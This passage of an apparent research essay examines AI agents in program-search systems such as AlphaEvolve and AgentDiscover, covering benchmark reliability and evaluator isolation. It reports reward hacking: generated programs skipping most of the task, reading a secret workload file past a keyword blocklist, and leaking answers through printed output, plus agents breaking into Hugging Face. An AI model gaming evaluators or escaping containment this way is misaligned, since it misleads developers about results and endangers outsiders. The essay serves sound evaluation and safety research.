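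In a companion analysis, *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that the number of runs can change which method looks best. On CloudCast, the data-copying problem, EvoX ranked last of three methods on a single run and first on the best of forty. On circle packing, OpenEvolve's expected result was 2.5472 for one run and 2.6234 for the best of forty. That difference is most of the gap between OpenEvolve and Vesper on the same model. Vesper's figures come from two runs per setting, and each of AgentDiscover's main results comes from one.

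*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes a similar test, in which an agent had to state a hypothesis, predict a score, write code, run it and reconcile the result with the prediction. The agent wrote a program to find the DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. On average across 132 proteins, the program beat STREME, a standard tool, and it ran 11 times faster.

Smith then fixed his analysis plan in advance and compared ten versions of the loop with independent draws from the same model. Seven versions did no better than the draws. The full procedure did worse than the draws and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version received only the problem, the interface and the last attempt. The agents also had web search, which made up about 1 per cent of their tool calls. This is one independent researcher's work, mostly on one problem, but he was testing his own system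 and the result went against it.

Extra information can also make programs less general. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted constructions that work for every size n, they got better results by showing AlphaEvolve its best solutions for small n only. Choosing the right information helped much more than providing more of it. On a problem about sets of points in finite fields, the system found only weak constructions until the researchers told it what size was achievable, without explaining how to reach it. It then immediately found much better ones.

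These results are compatible with the gains from agents. A model that gives a single reply wastes the attempt if its program crashes, while an agent can run the program and fix it. It is less clear that agents also gain from directing the search. AgentDiscover and CORAL matched or beat the fixed-rule systems on all eleven mathematical and systems problems that Farahbakhsh and colleagues report, but the agents in those two systems could also run experiments, which the generators in the fixed-rule systems couldn't.

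The clearest cost saving came on a problem about speeding up code on a simulated processor. AgentDiscover got the code down to 1,016 cycles for $25, while the best of four rivals, using the same model, spent $118 and reached 1,098. Another of the four, CORAL, whose agents also direct their search, reached 1,148. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute their lead over CORAL to cheaper use of memory, which is another reason to doubt that control of the search alone explains the gains.

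They also cite a comparison of 30 fixed search strategies, none of which reliably beat a simple baseline across models and problems. They treat this as a reason to let the agent choose the strategy, but it is also a reason to try the simple baseline first.

### Where the pressure came from

People made all of these changes, usually because they expected better results for the same money. Each step was small, from two programs in a prompt to a richer prompt, then a session with tools, then a session that chooses its own starting point. This pattern fits Sotala and Yampolskiy's prediction about owners, and it fits the commenter's worry about small steps even better. Both are predictions about people, so they would hold even if the generator had no goals.

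Armstrong's version has no support so far. None of these pipelines is known to have recommended that it be converted into an agent, and most of the problems they work on don't allow such an answer. The concern may still apply to systems that people ask for plans, such as an adviser on research strategy.

Gwern's economic argument fits the inner loop well, since a person approving each candidate would be the slowest part of it. People still decide whether to install a program, however. His claim that more access and tools improve answers holds for running and correcting code, but the evidence that reading more history or searching the web helps is weak.

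Drexler's account also fits. AgentDiscover works on one problem at a time, with caps on spending and session length, and divides the work among components with different permissions. The second agent, for example, can read transcripts but not candidate programs. Competition did favour agents, but people built them into bounded services. Bounding the task is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also working on a bounded task.

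The 2012 prediction about cutting corners holds better for containment than for the evaluator. Competition gives developers a reason to repair an exploitable evaluator, because leaving it that way gets them worthless programs. Weak containment mostly endangers outsiders, and the benchmarks on which these systems compete don't measure it.

### Whether the evaluator stayed out of reach

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the generator has no tools, so it can interfere with the evaluator only through its candidates. This restriction alone does not guarantee reliable evaluation. Three of the five evaluators that Oved and colleagues examined accepted programs that skipped most of the task, even though the generators were not agents.

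Vesper gave its agents closer access to the evaluator. Every agent's workspace descends from a starting copy that contains the evaluation code, and agents run that code while they work. Ishibashi and colleagues separate the workspaces only to prevent agents from overwriting each other's files. They rely on the second agent, which reads the candidates, to guard against exploitation. A comment in the code could persuade this agent, which runs on a less capable model than the agents it checks.

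Farahbakhsh and colleagues moved the evaluator out again, so their agent's container never holds the evaluation code. A server takes a copy of the submitted program, runs it in a separate container, normally without network access, and returns the score. The agent can read the database but can write to it only through fixed tools. The server also records which earlier candidates the agent looked at, separately from those the agent claims to have used.

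Even so, hidden data leaked in the load-balancing problem that Cheng and colleagues also used. A program's score depends on how well its arrangement of experts suits the next recorded workload, so the workloads have to stay secret. The agent couldn't open the workload file, but the programs it submitted ran in an environment with access to it. Programs that read the file raised the balance score from 0.25 to 0.44. A list of forbidden keywords didn't stop them, because a program can assemble a file name from pieces.

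The agent also received whatever its programs printed, and the evaluator replayed the same workloads in the same order each time. Some candidate programs printed their inputs, and later ones contained the answers. This raised the best score to 0.201, from 0.153 for a program that did not use the leaked answers. The agent could not have learned the workloads from scores alone. Farahbakhsh and colleagues now replace the private data with an empty directory and withhold printed output and error messages.

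AgentDiscover describes corrections to several other evaluators inherited from earlier work, but doesn't claim that all of them were audited. The transaction scheduling evaluator isn't among those corrected, and *Evolution or Illusion?* found that a standard evaluator for this problem accepts schedules that omit transactions. If AgentDiscover used the same evaluator, somebody should rerun its program, which beat every rival on that problem, and check that the schedule includes every transaction.
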